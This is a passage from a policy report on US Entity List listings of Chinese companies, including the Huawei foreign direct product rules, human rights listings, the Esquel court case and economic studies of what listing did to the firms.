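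BIS listed the other three companies because of who owned them. Sugon held a majority of Higon, which held a majority of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, a designer of server chips, and a large share of a second Chengdu company. BIS inferred a "significant risk" from this ownership, as it had for Huawei's affiliates, and did not describe any military work by the three.

### How Huawei kept buying chips

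The 2019 listing left a gap in the supply of chips. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed chips, but it relied on outside factories to make them. A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs is called a foundry. A typical order went through these steps:

1. HiSilicon's engineers drew up a chip, using specialized design software that was often American.
2. They sent the design to a foundry outside the United States.
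3. The foundry made and tested the chip on machines that included American ones, or ones based on American technology.
4. The foundry shipped the finished chip to Huawei.

The Entity List required a license for sending Huawei any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The chip in the fourth step was usually not subject to them, because it was made abroad and had never been in the United States, and the American machines and technology used to make it did not count as American content.

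BIS already had a foreign direct product rule for goods made abroad with American technology. Whether it applied depended on the class of American technology, the class of the finished item and the country of destination. The rule covered items controlled for national security reasons and certain military and space goods, so it did not cover ordinary phone chips. American companies could no longer freely sell chips to Huawei, but foreign foundries could sell it chips they had made with American tools.

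BIS regarded such orders as a way of undermining the listing, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Imposes Additional Trade Restrictions on Huawei*. Huawei broke no American rule by placing them, because the rule covered less than BIS wanted.

### The rules of May and August 2020

The new version of the foreign direct product rule took effect on May 15, 2020 (the notice is on govinfo). BIS created a "footnote 1" to the Entity List and attached it to every Huawei entry. For a company with that footnote, the rule now depended on the American technology or software behind a product and on whether the seller knew the product was going to the company, regardless of the finished product's class or destination country.

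The footnote covered two groups of items. The first was items that Huawei itself produced or developed with certain American technology or software, such as a chip design made with American design programs. The second was items that a foreign factory made from Huawei's designs, if the factory or a "major component" of it was the product of specified American technology or software. BIS defined a major component as any equipment essential to making the item to specification, including testing equipment.

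The rule's broad list of technologies came from the electronics, computer and telecommunications categories of the control list, and included some that the United States controls only for antiterrorism reasons, one of its lightest forms of control. The rule could therefore apply to a foundry with nothing especially sensitive on its production line.

A foundry in Taiwan with an order for a phone chip from HiSilicon, for example, had to find out whether any essential machine on the line, including the testers, was made with the specified American technology. If one was, and Huawei had developed the chip's design, the foundry needed a license from Washington to deliver the chip. The requirement applied even though the foundry, the chip and the shipment were all outside the United States, and even if the design was not subject to the EAR. A foundry that ignored the rule risked losing its own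 access to American goods, a loss that had recently seriously harmed ZTE.

BIS let foundries deliver chips without the new license until September 14, 2020, if they had started making them before May 15. Huawei stockpiled chips in the months before the deadline.

The May rule covered only chips made to Huawei's designs, so a foundry could still use the same machines to make another company's standard chip, which that company could sell to Huawei. BIS closed this route on August 17, 2020, with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*. The new rule covered a wide range of ordinary commercial products (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*). It also covered silicon wafers, finished or unfinished, so a foundry could not avoid the rule by leaving the last steps of production to another company.

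The table shows how these changes affected four chips, assuming that any foreign-made chip contains too little controlled American content to come under the EAR on that basis.

| Chip sold to Huawei | From May 2019 | From May 2020 | From August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | License | License | License |
| Huawei's design, made abroad with covered American tools | No license | License | License |
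| Another company's design, made abroad with covered American tools | No license | No license | License |
| Made abroad without any covered American technology or software | No license | No license | No license |

In principle, a foundry could avoid the rule by replacing all its American tools. This was difficult because the rule defined a major component so broadly that a single essential American tester was enough to bring the whole chip under it.

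In August BIS also clarified that the Entity List requirement applies whatever part a listed company plays in a sale, so a Huawei affiliate could not buy parts for somebody else to use. BIS made a narrow exception that let American engineers share low-level technology with Huawei's representatives in a standards organization if the purpose was to develop or revise a standard. Without the exception, a company might have needed a license to explain its own proposal at a meeting that Huawei attended.

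Until the 2020 rules, a listing added a license requirement to goods that were already subject to American law. Under those rules, a foreign-made chip could become subject to American law because of who was buying it. BIS later used the same approach, with other footnotes and technologies, against buyers including Russian military users.

### SMIC and the 10-nanometer line

Once foreign foundries needed licenses, Huawei's obvious alternative was a Chinese foundry. On December 18, 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed SMIC, China's leading foundry, and ten related companies. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) gives two reasons. One was China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, which aims to let the military benefit from civilian technology. The other was "evidence of activities" between SMIC and Chinese military-industrial companies of concern. BIS did not publish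 the evidence or name those military-industrial companies.

The notice does not mention Huawei, but Dorsey & Whitney's *US Govt Sanctions Chinese and Russian Entities* (2021) noted that SMIC supplied Huawei with important components, so the listing would probably set back Huawei too.

SMIC's terms were less strict than Huawei's. Exporters needed a license to send it any item subject to the EAR, but BIS set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers and below, including extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest patterns. The nanometer figure is a label for a generation of chipmaking technology, with smaller numbers for newer, denser generations. BIS said it would review license applications for all other items case by case. *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (Export Compliance Daily, 2020) reports that a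 senior Commerce official confirmed this policy on a call with reporters.

The presumption of denial for SMIC covered only items "uniquely" required to make advanced chips. A cleaning machine that serves a 28-nanometer line and a 7-nanometer line equally well, for example, would not meet that test, so an application to sell it to SMIC would avoid the presumption. *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, notes that BIS did not list which items met the test. Suppliers had to find out what was covered by applying for licenses.

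| Listing | Stated reason | Terms when listed |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE, March 2016 | Scheme to reexport American goods to Iran | All items; presumption of denial, lifted after 16 days by a temporary license |
| Fujian Jinhua, October 2018 | Threat to American makers of memory chips for the military | All items; presumption of denial |
| Huawei, May 2019 | Indictment over Iran sanctions | All items; presumption of denial, with a partial temporary license |
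| Sugon and others, June 2019 | Military uses of supercomputers, or ownership by Sugon | All items; presumption of denial |
| SMIC, December 2020 | Ties to the Chinese military industry | All items; presumption of denial only for advanced chipmaking items |

BIS also did not extend the Huawei chip rule to SMIC in that notice. A Dutch or Japanese company could still sell SMIC a chipmaking machine without an American license, as long as the machine contained little controlled American content and no other part of the regulations covered it.

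The December notice added 77 parties for reasons that had little in common. BIS listed NucTech, a Chinese maker of cargo scanners, because its "lower performing equipment" weakened American efforts to stop the smuggling of nuclear materials. The same notice removed Ben-Gurion University, the first entity ever listed.

### The argument over trade

The administration defended these measures on security grounds. The United States had accused ZTE and Huawei of breaking sanctions law, and ZTE had admitted it. Sugon had said that it had military customers. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross justified SMIC's listing by citing Chinese state subsidies and military-civil fusion, and said it would keep American technology from supporting China's military. On this view, an exporter cannot treat a Chinese chip company's civilian business as a safeguard, because the state can turn the company's skills to military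 use at any time.

That argument has force, but it would apply to almost any capable Chinese technology company. It can explain why the United States might worry about chipmakers in general, but not why BIS chose SMIC in December 2020. Explaining that choice would require the evidence about SMIC's own dealings, which BIS did not disclose.

Critics saw the listings as weapons in the trade war that Trump began with tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. Clarke called the Jinhua listing "another salvo in the proxy trade war" and described it as support for Micron. DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua* (2018) also reported it alongside the tariff dispute. Commerce said its activation of ZTE's denial order in April 2018 was "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions", but a month later Trump offered to help the company.

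ZTE is the best evidence for the objection. Commerce had found that the company repeatedly lied to the government, and the facts had not changed when Trump intervened in May. His intervention suggested that governments could negotiate the penalty for breaking export law, which gave Beijing a reason to raise other companies' cases in trade talks. The department could answer that the second settlement was tougher than the first, with a larger payment, a new board and a compliance team inside the company. Even so, the settlement followed a president's promise of relief, which makes it look different from one based only on the evidence. The relief was also from a denial order, over which the interagency committee had no vote.

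BIS's actions weaken the case that Huawei's listing was a bargaining chip. BIS added affiliates in two further rounds, ended the temporary license and twice extended its controls over foreign-made chips. An administration that only wanted to trade the listing away would have had less reason to take those steps, although a stronger restriction also gives more leverage in a negotiation.

In the Jinhua case, the security and commercial motives cannot be separated. The Commerce Department argued that national security required an American industry profitable enough to supply the military, so protecting Micron from a competitor was the security measure. This argument has no clear limit, because the military also buys steel, batteries, ships and clothing, and a cheap foreign producer of any of them could damage its American suppliers.

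### AI and chip companies since 2022

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole, not just to named companies, and it added further rules in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a decisive shift from restrictions on particular firms toward the computing power behind advanced AI. The Entity List still had a separate role, because the country-wide rules depend on a chip's performance and a manufacturer can design one that stays within the limits. Nvidia did this with the H800 processors that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 and R1 models. A listed company normally needs a license even for a chip that complies, and for ordinary EAR99 items used with it, such as cables and fans.

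BIS's reasons since then have mostly concerned the Chinese military, as with Sugon and SMIC. In August 2022 it added seven Chinese organizations for supporting China's military modernization, and it gave a similar reason in September 2025 for adding Beijing Fudan Microelectronics and its six related firms. These reasons fit the wording of section 744.11 better than the economic argument against Jinhua did. They are also broad, because a company that sells general-purpose chips in China may well have a military or police customer, and BIS does not have to show that the customer used an American part.

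## 2019 to 2024: listings over human rights, surveillance and the South China Sea

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was cutting Huawei off from foreign-made chips, it began listing Chinese organizations for conduct that did not involve weapons programs or the diversion of American goods. Between October 2019 and December 2020 it added police bureaus, camera makers, a cotton mill and dredging companies, among others. The Biden administration continued the practice and extended it to Myanmar's military and two Israeli spyware firms. The cotton mill sued, and in July 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend its listing.

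### Police and cameras in Xinjiang

On October 9, 2019, BIS listed 28 organizations over China's treatment of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in its northwestern region of Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies: the regional Public Security Bureau, eighteen local bureaus and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies. Hikvision and Dahua are two of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu develop facial recognition, and iFlytek specializes in speech recognition. The remaining two were Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin.

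The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives the same reason for listing all 28 entities, that they had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance". BIS distinguished the police, who were "engaging in" activities contrary to American foreign policy, from the companies, which were "enabling" those activities. A company could therefore go on the list for what its customers did with its products. BIS did not say which systems any company had sold or which bureaus had bought them. Dahua's entry has two addresses in Urumqi, the regional capital, but these show only that the company had offices there.

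The law firm Baker McKenzie's alert *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations* described the 2019 listings as apparently the first use of the list against companies over human rights. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in the cotton mill's case, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), gives the same year for the first human rights listings. BIS had dropped human rights wording from the draft of section 744.11 in 2008. According to the court, the Commerce Department had been stating since November 2012 that human rights abuses were contrary to American interests, but it listed no one on this ground for another seven years.

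Exporters needed a license to send the 28 organizations any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS applied a presumption of denial, except for some protective and detection equipment, which it would review case by case. A supplier might get approval to sell protective masks to the Urumqi police, but was unlikely to get it for computer servers.

In June 2020 BIS added nine more organizations, including the Ministry of Public Security's forensic science institute, the textile company Aksu Huafu, the facial recognition firm CloudWalk and the telecommunications company FiberHome. Its notice, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), adds "forced labor" to the abuses listed in the earlier one. BIS again accused the group as a whole, so readers must guess that forced labor refers to the textile company. The June rule also corrected two of the October entries,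 which had lacked the companies' full legal names. SenseTime had been listed for eight months only as "Sense Time", so an exporter searching for the name as one word could have missed it.

### Forced labor and genetic data

On July 22, 2020, BIS listed eleven more companies in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020). BIS accused nine of them of "the practice of forced labor involving members of Muslim minority groups". These included Changji Esquel Textile, a mill that later sued over its listing, along with Hetian Haolin Hair Accessories, Hetian Taida Apparel, Hefei Bitland Information Technology and Nanchang O-Film Tech, which makes parts for phone cameras. The other two, Xinjiang Silk Road BGI and Beijing Liuhe BGI, were subsidiaries of the Chinese genomics company BGI, listed for "conducting genetic analyses used to further the repression" of the same minorities.

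Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, BIS also promised case-by-case review of items needed to detect, identify or treat infectious disease, both for the eleven new entries and for the 37 it had made in October and June. This exception is hard to apply to the two BGI companies, because a machine that sequences a virus can often sequence human DNA as well. BIS would have to rely on the supplier's account of how the buyer would use the machine, or attach conditions to the license.

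In December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its human rights listings beyond Xinjiang, adding the drone maker DJI, the technology company Kuang-Chi, and two scientific suppliers, AGCU Scientech and China National Scientific Instruments and Materials. BIS wrote that the four had enabled abuses within China through "abusive genetic collection and analysis or high-technology surveillance, and/or" had helped to export items that aid repressive governments elsewhere. It did not specify which company had done what, so DJI's customers could not tell whether the government objected to the use of its drones in Xinjiang, their sale abroad, or both.

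### The island builders

On August 27, 2020, BIS listed 24 companies for helping build artificial islands in the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of its neighbors. According to the Commerce Department, China had dredged and built up more than 3,000 acres at seven sites since 2013, and the new islands had air defense and anti-ship missiles.

Five of the companies were units of China Communications Construction Company, a state-owned group. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had evidence that they "enabled China to reclaim and militarize disputed outposts", and gave Mischief Reef as an example. In July 2016 an international tribunal had ruled that the reef was part of the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the waters in which a country has the sole right to natural resources.

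The evidence against the other 19 was much thinner. BIS wrote that they "similarly have been involved" in land reclamation, but most seem to make radios, cables, navigation equipment or other electronics, and two are military research institutes of a state electronics group. Such firms are unlikely to have reclaimed any land themselves. BIS probably meant that they had equipped the bases. That would fit the department's press release, which gives the offense as helping to "construct and militarize" the islands.

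BIS did not list the parent, China Communications Construction Company, until December. Entries do not cover affiliates, so for almost four months an American supplier could sell to the parent without a license, as long as the goods were not meant for one of the five units. The December rule also added four shipbuilders for their part in China's efforts to assert "unlawful maritime claims" and to keep other coastal states from developing offshore resources.

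### How BIS applied section 744.11

None of the five examples of conduct in section 744.11 covers surveillance, forced labor or land reclamation, so the End-User Review Committee relied on the section's general wording about American interests when it listed entities on those grounds.

| Date | Parties | Stated conduct | Interest that BIS cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 28 | Detention and surveillance in Xinjiang | Foreign policy |
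| June 2020 | 9 | The same, and forced labor | Foreign policy |
| July 2020 | 11 | Forced labor; genetic analysis | Foreign policy |
| August 2020 | 24 | Building and militarizing islands | National security |
| December 2020 | 4 | Surveillance, genetic collection, exports to repressive governments | Foreign policy |
| December 2020 | 5 | Island building; pressing maritime claims | National security for the construction group; none specified for the shipbuilders |

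In the Xinjiang notices, BIS also tried to connect the listings to American goods by saying that reviewing exports in advance would help keep items subject to the EAR "from being used in" activities contrary to American foreign policy. This makes sense for a camera company, whose products may contain American chips, and for a police laboratory that buys American sequencing machines. It makes much less sense for a hair accessories factory, because BIS objected to how the factory treated its workers, whatever equipment it used. In the August notice, BIS claimed only that advance review would help prevent violations of the rules "or otherwise protect" American interests, which requires no connection to American goods.

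Unlike the others, the island listings were backed by an outside legal ruling. BIS had refused in 2008 to tie section 744.11 to international standards, but in 2020 it cited the tribunal's decision on Mischief Reef. The tribunal had acted under the Law of the Sea Convention, which the United States has never ratified.

### The Esquel case

Changji Esquel Textile runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang and belongs to the Esquel group, a family-owned clothing manufacturer based in Hong Kong. It denied using forced labor and asked BIS to remove it from the list. In July 2021, almost a year after the listing, the company and two related companies sued.

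On July 31 the committee decided to remove the mill "subject to certain conditions", and the two sides postponed the court hearing. By late August the government still had not given a date, so Esquel asked the court to go ahead. Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to suspend the listing while the case continued (*Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, 2021). The D.C. Circuit upheld his decision on July 19, 2022, when the mill was still on the list nearly a year after the committee had agreed to remove it.

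Both sides argued about three clauses of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018:

- The list clause orders the Commerce Secretary to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten American national security and foreign policy. It refers to a policy with five concerns: weapons proliferation, destabilizing arms purchases, terrorism, threatening military programs and interference with critical infrastructure.
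- The human rights clause says that export controls should also carry out American foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy".
- The catch-all clause tells the Secretary to take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", as long as no law prohibits it.

Esquel argued that the list clause sets the only grounds for listing and does not include human rights. The government replied that protecting human rights is one of the act's purposes, so the catch-all clause lets the Secretary list abusers. It also argued that Congress had modeled much of the act on the existing regulations, under which BIS already listed companies for other reasons. Judge Walton agreed, citing the 2015 listing of the Yuzhno-Kirinskoye oil and gas field over Russia's actions in Ukraine as an example. The D.C. Circuit rejected Esquel's four further arguments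 for its reading.

| Esquel's argument | The D.C. Circuit's answer |
|---|---|
| By naming five concerns for the list, Congress ruled out any others. | This kind of inference is weak when Congress has left an agency discretion, and the catch-all clause grants the power separately. |
| The list clause is specific, so it overrides the general catch-all clause. | A specific clause prevails only in a conflict, and the list clause is silent on human rights. |
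| If the catch-all clause allows listings, the list clause has no purpose. | The list clause makes some listings compulsory, while the catch-all clause makes others optional. |
| Congress was considering a bill to add human rights abuses to the five concerns, which would be pointless if BIS already had the power. | The bill would settle the dispute and make such listings compulsory, and a bill that has not become law cannot change what the 2018 act means. |

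Esquel also weakened its case when its lawyers conceded that the Secretary could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers. The remaining dispute was mostly over which list the mill should be on. That could still matter to a clothing company that did not want to be listed with suppliers of bomb parts, but it gave the judges little reason to think that Congress had forbidden the listing.

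The standard of review made Esquel's task harder still. Companies that object to a federal agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges ask whether the decision was reasonable and supported by enough evidence. The 2018 act exempts export controls from that review. Esquel could argue only that BIS had acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers, which meant showing that BIS had broken a clear and mandatory prohibition. The D.C. Circuit compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass", a long and usually hopeless throw in American football. The court also owed the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs.

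The judges decided only that Esquel was unlikely to win, which is not a final judgment on the law, although they wrote that human rights listings fall "comfortably" within the catch-all clause. They did not decide whether the mill had used forced labor. Esquel had complained that BIS gave none of the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires, and had pointed to clean audits. Judge Walton answered that the regulation does not oblige BIS to show its evidence to a listed company, and the D.C. Circuit said that this kind of review gave it "no occasion to flyspeck" the committee's findings. Esquel had also claimed a violation of its constitutional right to due process, but it did not rely on that claim in seeking the injunction, so neither court ruled on it.

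In March 2023, BIS amended section 744.11 to confirm that protecting human rights "throughout the world" is a foreign policy interest that the committee considers, and it cited the Esquel ruling in support, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends EAR to Explicitly Include Protection of Human Rights* (2023). The same rule added eleven entities to the list, including five Hikvision subsidiaries and the national police of Nicaragua.

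### When a company needs few American goods

A license requirement hurts a company only to the extent that it needs goods subject to the EAR. Hikvision needed chips and other components for its cameras, but it could buy many of them from foreign makers. According to CNAS, Huawei and its affiliates were the only Chinese companies to which the first Trump administration applied a foreign direct product rule. In 2022 the press reported that the Biden administration was considering putting Hikvision on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, which would have frozen its assets. CNAS suggested that officials might have been frustrated by the "minimal impact" of existing measures on the company.

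The police bodies had little trade in ordinary American goods to lose. In the summer of 2020, the Treasury froze the assets of the regional Public Security Bureau, which barred Americans from dealing with it. Since then, the bureau's Entity List listing has mainly affected foreign dealers who resell American goods.

The list is even less suited to combating forced labor. A factory that uses forced labor usually makes its money by selling its products abroad, and American retailers could still order from Hetian Haolin Hair Accessories after it was listed in July 2020 without breaking the export rules. Import controls address the problem more directly. In June 2021 BIS listed the silicon producer Hoshine over forced labor in Xinjiang, and US Customs began stopping goods containing its silica products at the border. That December Congress passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which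 bars imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove that they were made without forced labor.

A listing can still badly damage a company's reputation. Esquel told Judge Walton that it had lost access to items subject to the EAR, that its reputation had suffered, and that it had lost market share, laid off workers and lost money it could never recover. Only the loss of access follows directly from the license requirement. The other losses probably came largely from customers and suppliers avoiding a listed company. The judge wrote that he was "not unsympathetic", but he did not need to decide whether the losses were real. The trade publication Just Style carried the complaint in the headline *Esquel workers globally pay price for US shoddy enforcement action*. If the headline is right, the listing also hurt workers in other countries who had no connection with Xinjiang.

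The same pressure gives the government leverage. Esquel had enough to lose that it petitioned and sued, and the committee was willing to discuss terms for removing it from the list. A company that sells mainly to Chinese police forces has less reason to bargain, because its customers are unlikely to care about an American listing. The list may therefore put more pressure on exporters with Western customers than on the companies most involved in surveillance.

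### Myanmar, spyware and biotechnology

The Biden administration made its first human rights listings within weeks of taking office. In March 2021, a month after Myanmar's generals overthrew the elected government, BIS listed the country's ministries of defense and home affairs and two military-owned conglomerates. In July it added companies with commercial links to the military, including the Chinese copper producer Wanbao Mining, which shared revenue from its mines in Myanmar with one of those conglomerates. BIS listed Wanbao for helping to fund the military and did not accuse it of taking part in the violence that followed the coup.

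In November 2021 BIS listed two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, for supplying foreign governments with spyware that secretly takes over a target's phone or computer. BIS said these governments had used it against officials, journalists, business people, activists, academics and embassy staff. The listing requires American companies to get a license before sending either firm goods, software or technology, which could include the computers and programs the firms use to develop and test their tools. It does not stop them from selling spyware, because software they write in Israel without much controlled American content is outside the EAR.

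The NSO listing was also the kind that commenters had feared in 2008, because it was for conduct that was lawful in an allied country. Israel, a close ally, licenses exports of such spyware through its defense ministry. Because the targets included embassy staff, the United States had a security interest in the matter as well as a moral one.

The biotechnology listings had two grounds, military use and government surveillance or repression. In 2020 BIS accused two BGI subsidiaries of doing analyses that served repression. In December 2021 it listed China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its research institutes for using biotechnology to support the Chinese military, a reason close to the list's original purpose. When BIS listed three more BGI companies in March 2023, it cited risk rather than past conduct. It said there was a "significant risk" that their collection and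 analysis of genetic data would contribute to government surveillance, and also a risk that the data or technology would reach the military.

### Counting the Chinese additions

By August 2020 the list had more than 300 Chinese entities, according to The Nation Thailand's *U.S. sanctions more Chinese entities, this time for South China Sea activities* (2020), which called the list a favorite tool of the Trump administration. CNAS counts 259 Chinese persons that BIS added under the first Trump administration, about five a month, and 412 under President Biden up to August 30, 2024, more than nine a month. Both figures include Hong Kong and Macau and count every listed subsidiary separately, so a company with many affiliates adds many entries. Huawei and its affiliates in China made up 55 of the 71 Chinese persons that Trump's officials listed for evading sanctions and export controls on Iran.

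CNAS classified each addition by the reason BIS gave in its notice. It found that the Trump and Biden administrations both used the list mainly against China's military modernization. Trump's officials focused on nuclear weapons, drones, missiles, chips and supercomputers, while Biden's focused on technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as chips, quantum computing and biotechnology.

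CNAS also attributes 30 of the Trump administration's additions to the South China Sea. The August and December 2020 rules account for 29, and the other is probably China National Offshore Oil Corporation, which BIS listed in January 2021 over its role in China's maritime claims. The four notices on Xinjiang and other human rights abuses account for another 52, counting only the four companies in the December rule. The two groups make up a little under a third of the 259 additions, so the new uses of the list were substantial but did not replace the older ones.

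The Belfer Center counts differently, grouping affiliates under their parent companies. By its count, BIS added 58 Chinese parent companies in 2019. It gives a total of 180 Chinese companies for 2020 but does not say whether it grouped those too, so the apparent tripling may be partly due to a change of method. Its text also misdates the October 2019 Xinjiang listing to October 2020. If its data contain the same mistake, up to 28 names would be counted in 2020 instead of 2019.

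The Belfer Center describes a shift in listings from aerospace and missiles toward surveillance equipment and integrated circuits. It puts the "vast majority" of the 2020 additions in technology and surveillance, mainly artificial intelligence, facial recognition and chips. This does not fit BIS's notices for that year very well, since they include 29 companies listed over the South China Sea and 25 research institutes and test centers of a state shipbuilding group. The Belfer Center probably counted naval laboratories and makers of military radios as technology companies.

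### One list for many purposes

Esquel's lawyers argued that BIS had used the list for something it was never meant to do. Akin Gump, which represented the company, cites a National Law Journal headline about a "List Meant for Terrorists and Weapons Traffickers" in *NLJ Quotes James Tysse Argument in Entity List Case for Textile Co* (2022). That description is out of date, because by 2020 the list also included a Crimean port, a Siberian oil company and Huawei's training school. But many people outside the export business still see the list that way, and a company accused of mistreating workers suffers from the association.

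The mixture of reasons for listing also makes the list less useful to exporters. In 1997, a seller could infer from an entry that its goods might end up in a weapons program, and could be wary of similar buyers nearby. An entry for a cotton mill doesn't indicate that risk, yet the mill faces the same license requirement as a missile laboratory, covering "all items subject to the EAR".

Supporters of the human rights listings answer that Congress named human rights among the purposes of export controls, and that American companies should not supply goods used for repression. Global Labor Justice-International Labor Rights Forum's *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds Commerce Dept. Sanctions Against Luxury Shirt Maker* called the ruling a warning that companies profiting from forced labor now risk losing American customers and supplies. A public list backed by a government finding can influence buyers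 and investors who would ignore a campaign group's report.

That argument is strongest where American goods contribute to the abuse. Export controls can stop sales of chips for police cameras and sequencing machines for police laboratories, even if the buyer can sometimes find a substitute. The argument is weaker for the island builders, because most of the 3,000 acres already existed when BIS acted, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that the companies "must be held accountable", which is a reason to punish rather than prevent. It is weakest for the factories accused of forced labor, because the import law of December 2021 acts on their sales and puts the burden of proof on the importer, instead of leaving the accused company to argue with a committee whose evidence it cannot see.

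## What the 2018 to 2020 listings did to Chinese firms, American suppliers and Chinese policy

In the fullest study of company accounts, being put on the Entity List by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut the average Chinese firm's revenue by more than half over five years, though listed firms vary greatly in how much they depend on American goods. American suppliers also lost Chinese customers, including many that BIS had never listed. Researchers disagree about whether the listings made Chinese firms more inventive. Beijing responded with its own blacklists and blocking rules and spent more on replacing foreign chips.

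### How economists measure the effect of a listing

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose BIS lists a maker of circuit boards in 2020, and the company's revenue falls from 100 million yuan in 2019 to 90 million in 2021. Over the same two years, revenue at similar companies that BIS has not listed grows from 100 million to 120 million. The estimated effect of the listing is the 10 million yuan the company lost plus the 20 million of growth it missed, a reduction of 30 million. This assumes that without the listing the company would have grown as fast as the others.

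That assumption is doubtful because BIS tends to pick large firms in industries that the Chinese government wants to expand, not a random sample. Researchers can check whether the listed and unlisted groups moved in step before the listing, but this check misses anything that changed at the same time as the listing. If Beijing gives a company extra subsidies because the United States has listed it, the company's accounts show the combined effect of both. Huawei also delayed the harm by stockpiling chips before the 2020 rules took full effect.

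The listings may also affect the unlisted companies used for comparison. If nervous American suppliers drop all their Chinese customers, the unlisted companies suffer too, and the method understates the damage. If buyers leave a listed company for an unlisted rival, the rival gains, and the method overstates the damage.

### Smaller, but still in business

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) looks at the accounts of listed companies from 2012 to 2024. The three economists work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They searched Orbis, a commercial database, for 1,227 listed parties with Chinese addresses and found financial data for 660, but only 149 had enough years of data to use. They compared the companies listed in each year with similar companies that BIS had not yet listed.

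Over the five years after listing, the listed companies' revenue was on average 58 percent lower than the comparison implied. Cash was 51 percent lower, total assets 36 percent and employment 33 percent. The revenue gap widened from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five. Only companies that BIS listed before 2020 had five years of later data, so the 82 percent figure leaves out most of the listings.

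Profits did not change significantly, nor did two ratios that lenders use to judge whether a company can pay its debts. The companies seem to have used up their cash first and kept workers and equipment as long as they could, since they had more employees per yuan of sales after listing than before.

The size of the fall in sales is surprising, because a listing restricts what a company can buy. Albertson and colleagues suggest three reasons for it. The company's products may get worse without American parts, its customers may see the listing as a warning, or it may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. Changji Esquel Textile complained in court about the second kind of harm, damage to its reputation. The accounts do not show which reason matters most.

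The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, for several reasons:

- **Survivors.** A listed company needed at least three years of data after listing to enter the sample, so companies that closed quickly dropped out, as did every company listed in 2023 or 2024. This makes it less surprising that the remaining firms could pay their debts.
- **Affiliates.** The researchers could not see whether a listed company had moved business to a new or related firm. If it had, its own revenue would fall while the group's revenue did not.
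- **Size.** The average company in the sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan before listing. Huawei's was about a thousand times that, so the researchers must have left it out or capped its figures.

In a second test, they paired each listed company with an unlisted one drawn at random from the same industry, favoring companies with similar revenue, assets and profit, and repeated the draw many times. Revenue, staff and assets fell in this test too. Two studies using different data also found harm. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed companies with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found that the listed companies' total assets fell. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Management Science*, found that American sanctions hurt both the targeted companies and the companies that bought from them.

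After listing, revenue fell fastest at electronics and computer makers, which depended most on American parts. Computer companies cut staff within a year, while electronics companies kept their workers and saw their costs rise. Neither group's assets or debts changed significantly. Albertson and colleagues suggest that state support or easy access to Chinese bank loans may have protected some of these companies. Subsidies that coincide with listing can therefore hide some of its effects.

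### Did the listings make Chinese firms more inventive?

Critics of export controls often argue that a company cut off from American technology will develop its own. Several economists have found support for this. Albertson and colleagues cite four papers published in 2024 and 2025 that link listing to more patents, more research spending relative to a company's size or better research results. A research poster publicized in 2026 by HKUST, a Hong Kong university, presents the same conclusion for high-tech companies. Wang, Li and Wang reported in the journal Science in September 2026 that listed companies used and produced more scientific research.

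Other economists found no such gain, or a loss. In *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), published in Economics and Politics, Hayakawa and Yang found that listed companies spent no more on research than similar unlisted ones, either in total or relative to their size. Companies whose license applications faced stricter review did not increase their spending the most, as they should have if shortages of American goods drove companies to do more research.

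Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) found that listed companies produced fewer and lower-quality patents. They traced most of the decline to the companies collaborating less with American inventors. The decline was smaller for companies that already had many patents or worked in fields where China was close to the American frontier.

| Study | What it measured | Result for listed firms |
|---|---|---|
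| Hayakawa and Yang | Research spending, 2015 to 2022 | No increase |
| Cao and colleagues | Number and quality of patents | Both fell, less so for strong innovators |
| Han and colleagues | Innovation and company performance | Listed firms suffered; their suppliers became more productive |
| Albertson and colleagues | Value of patents, licenses and other intangible assets | Down 61 percent on average, with some recovery after four years |

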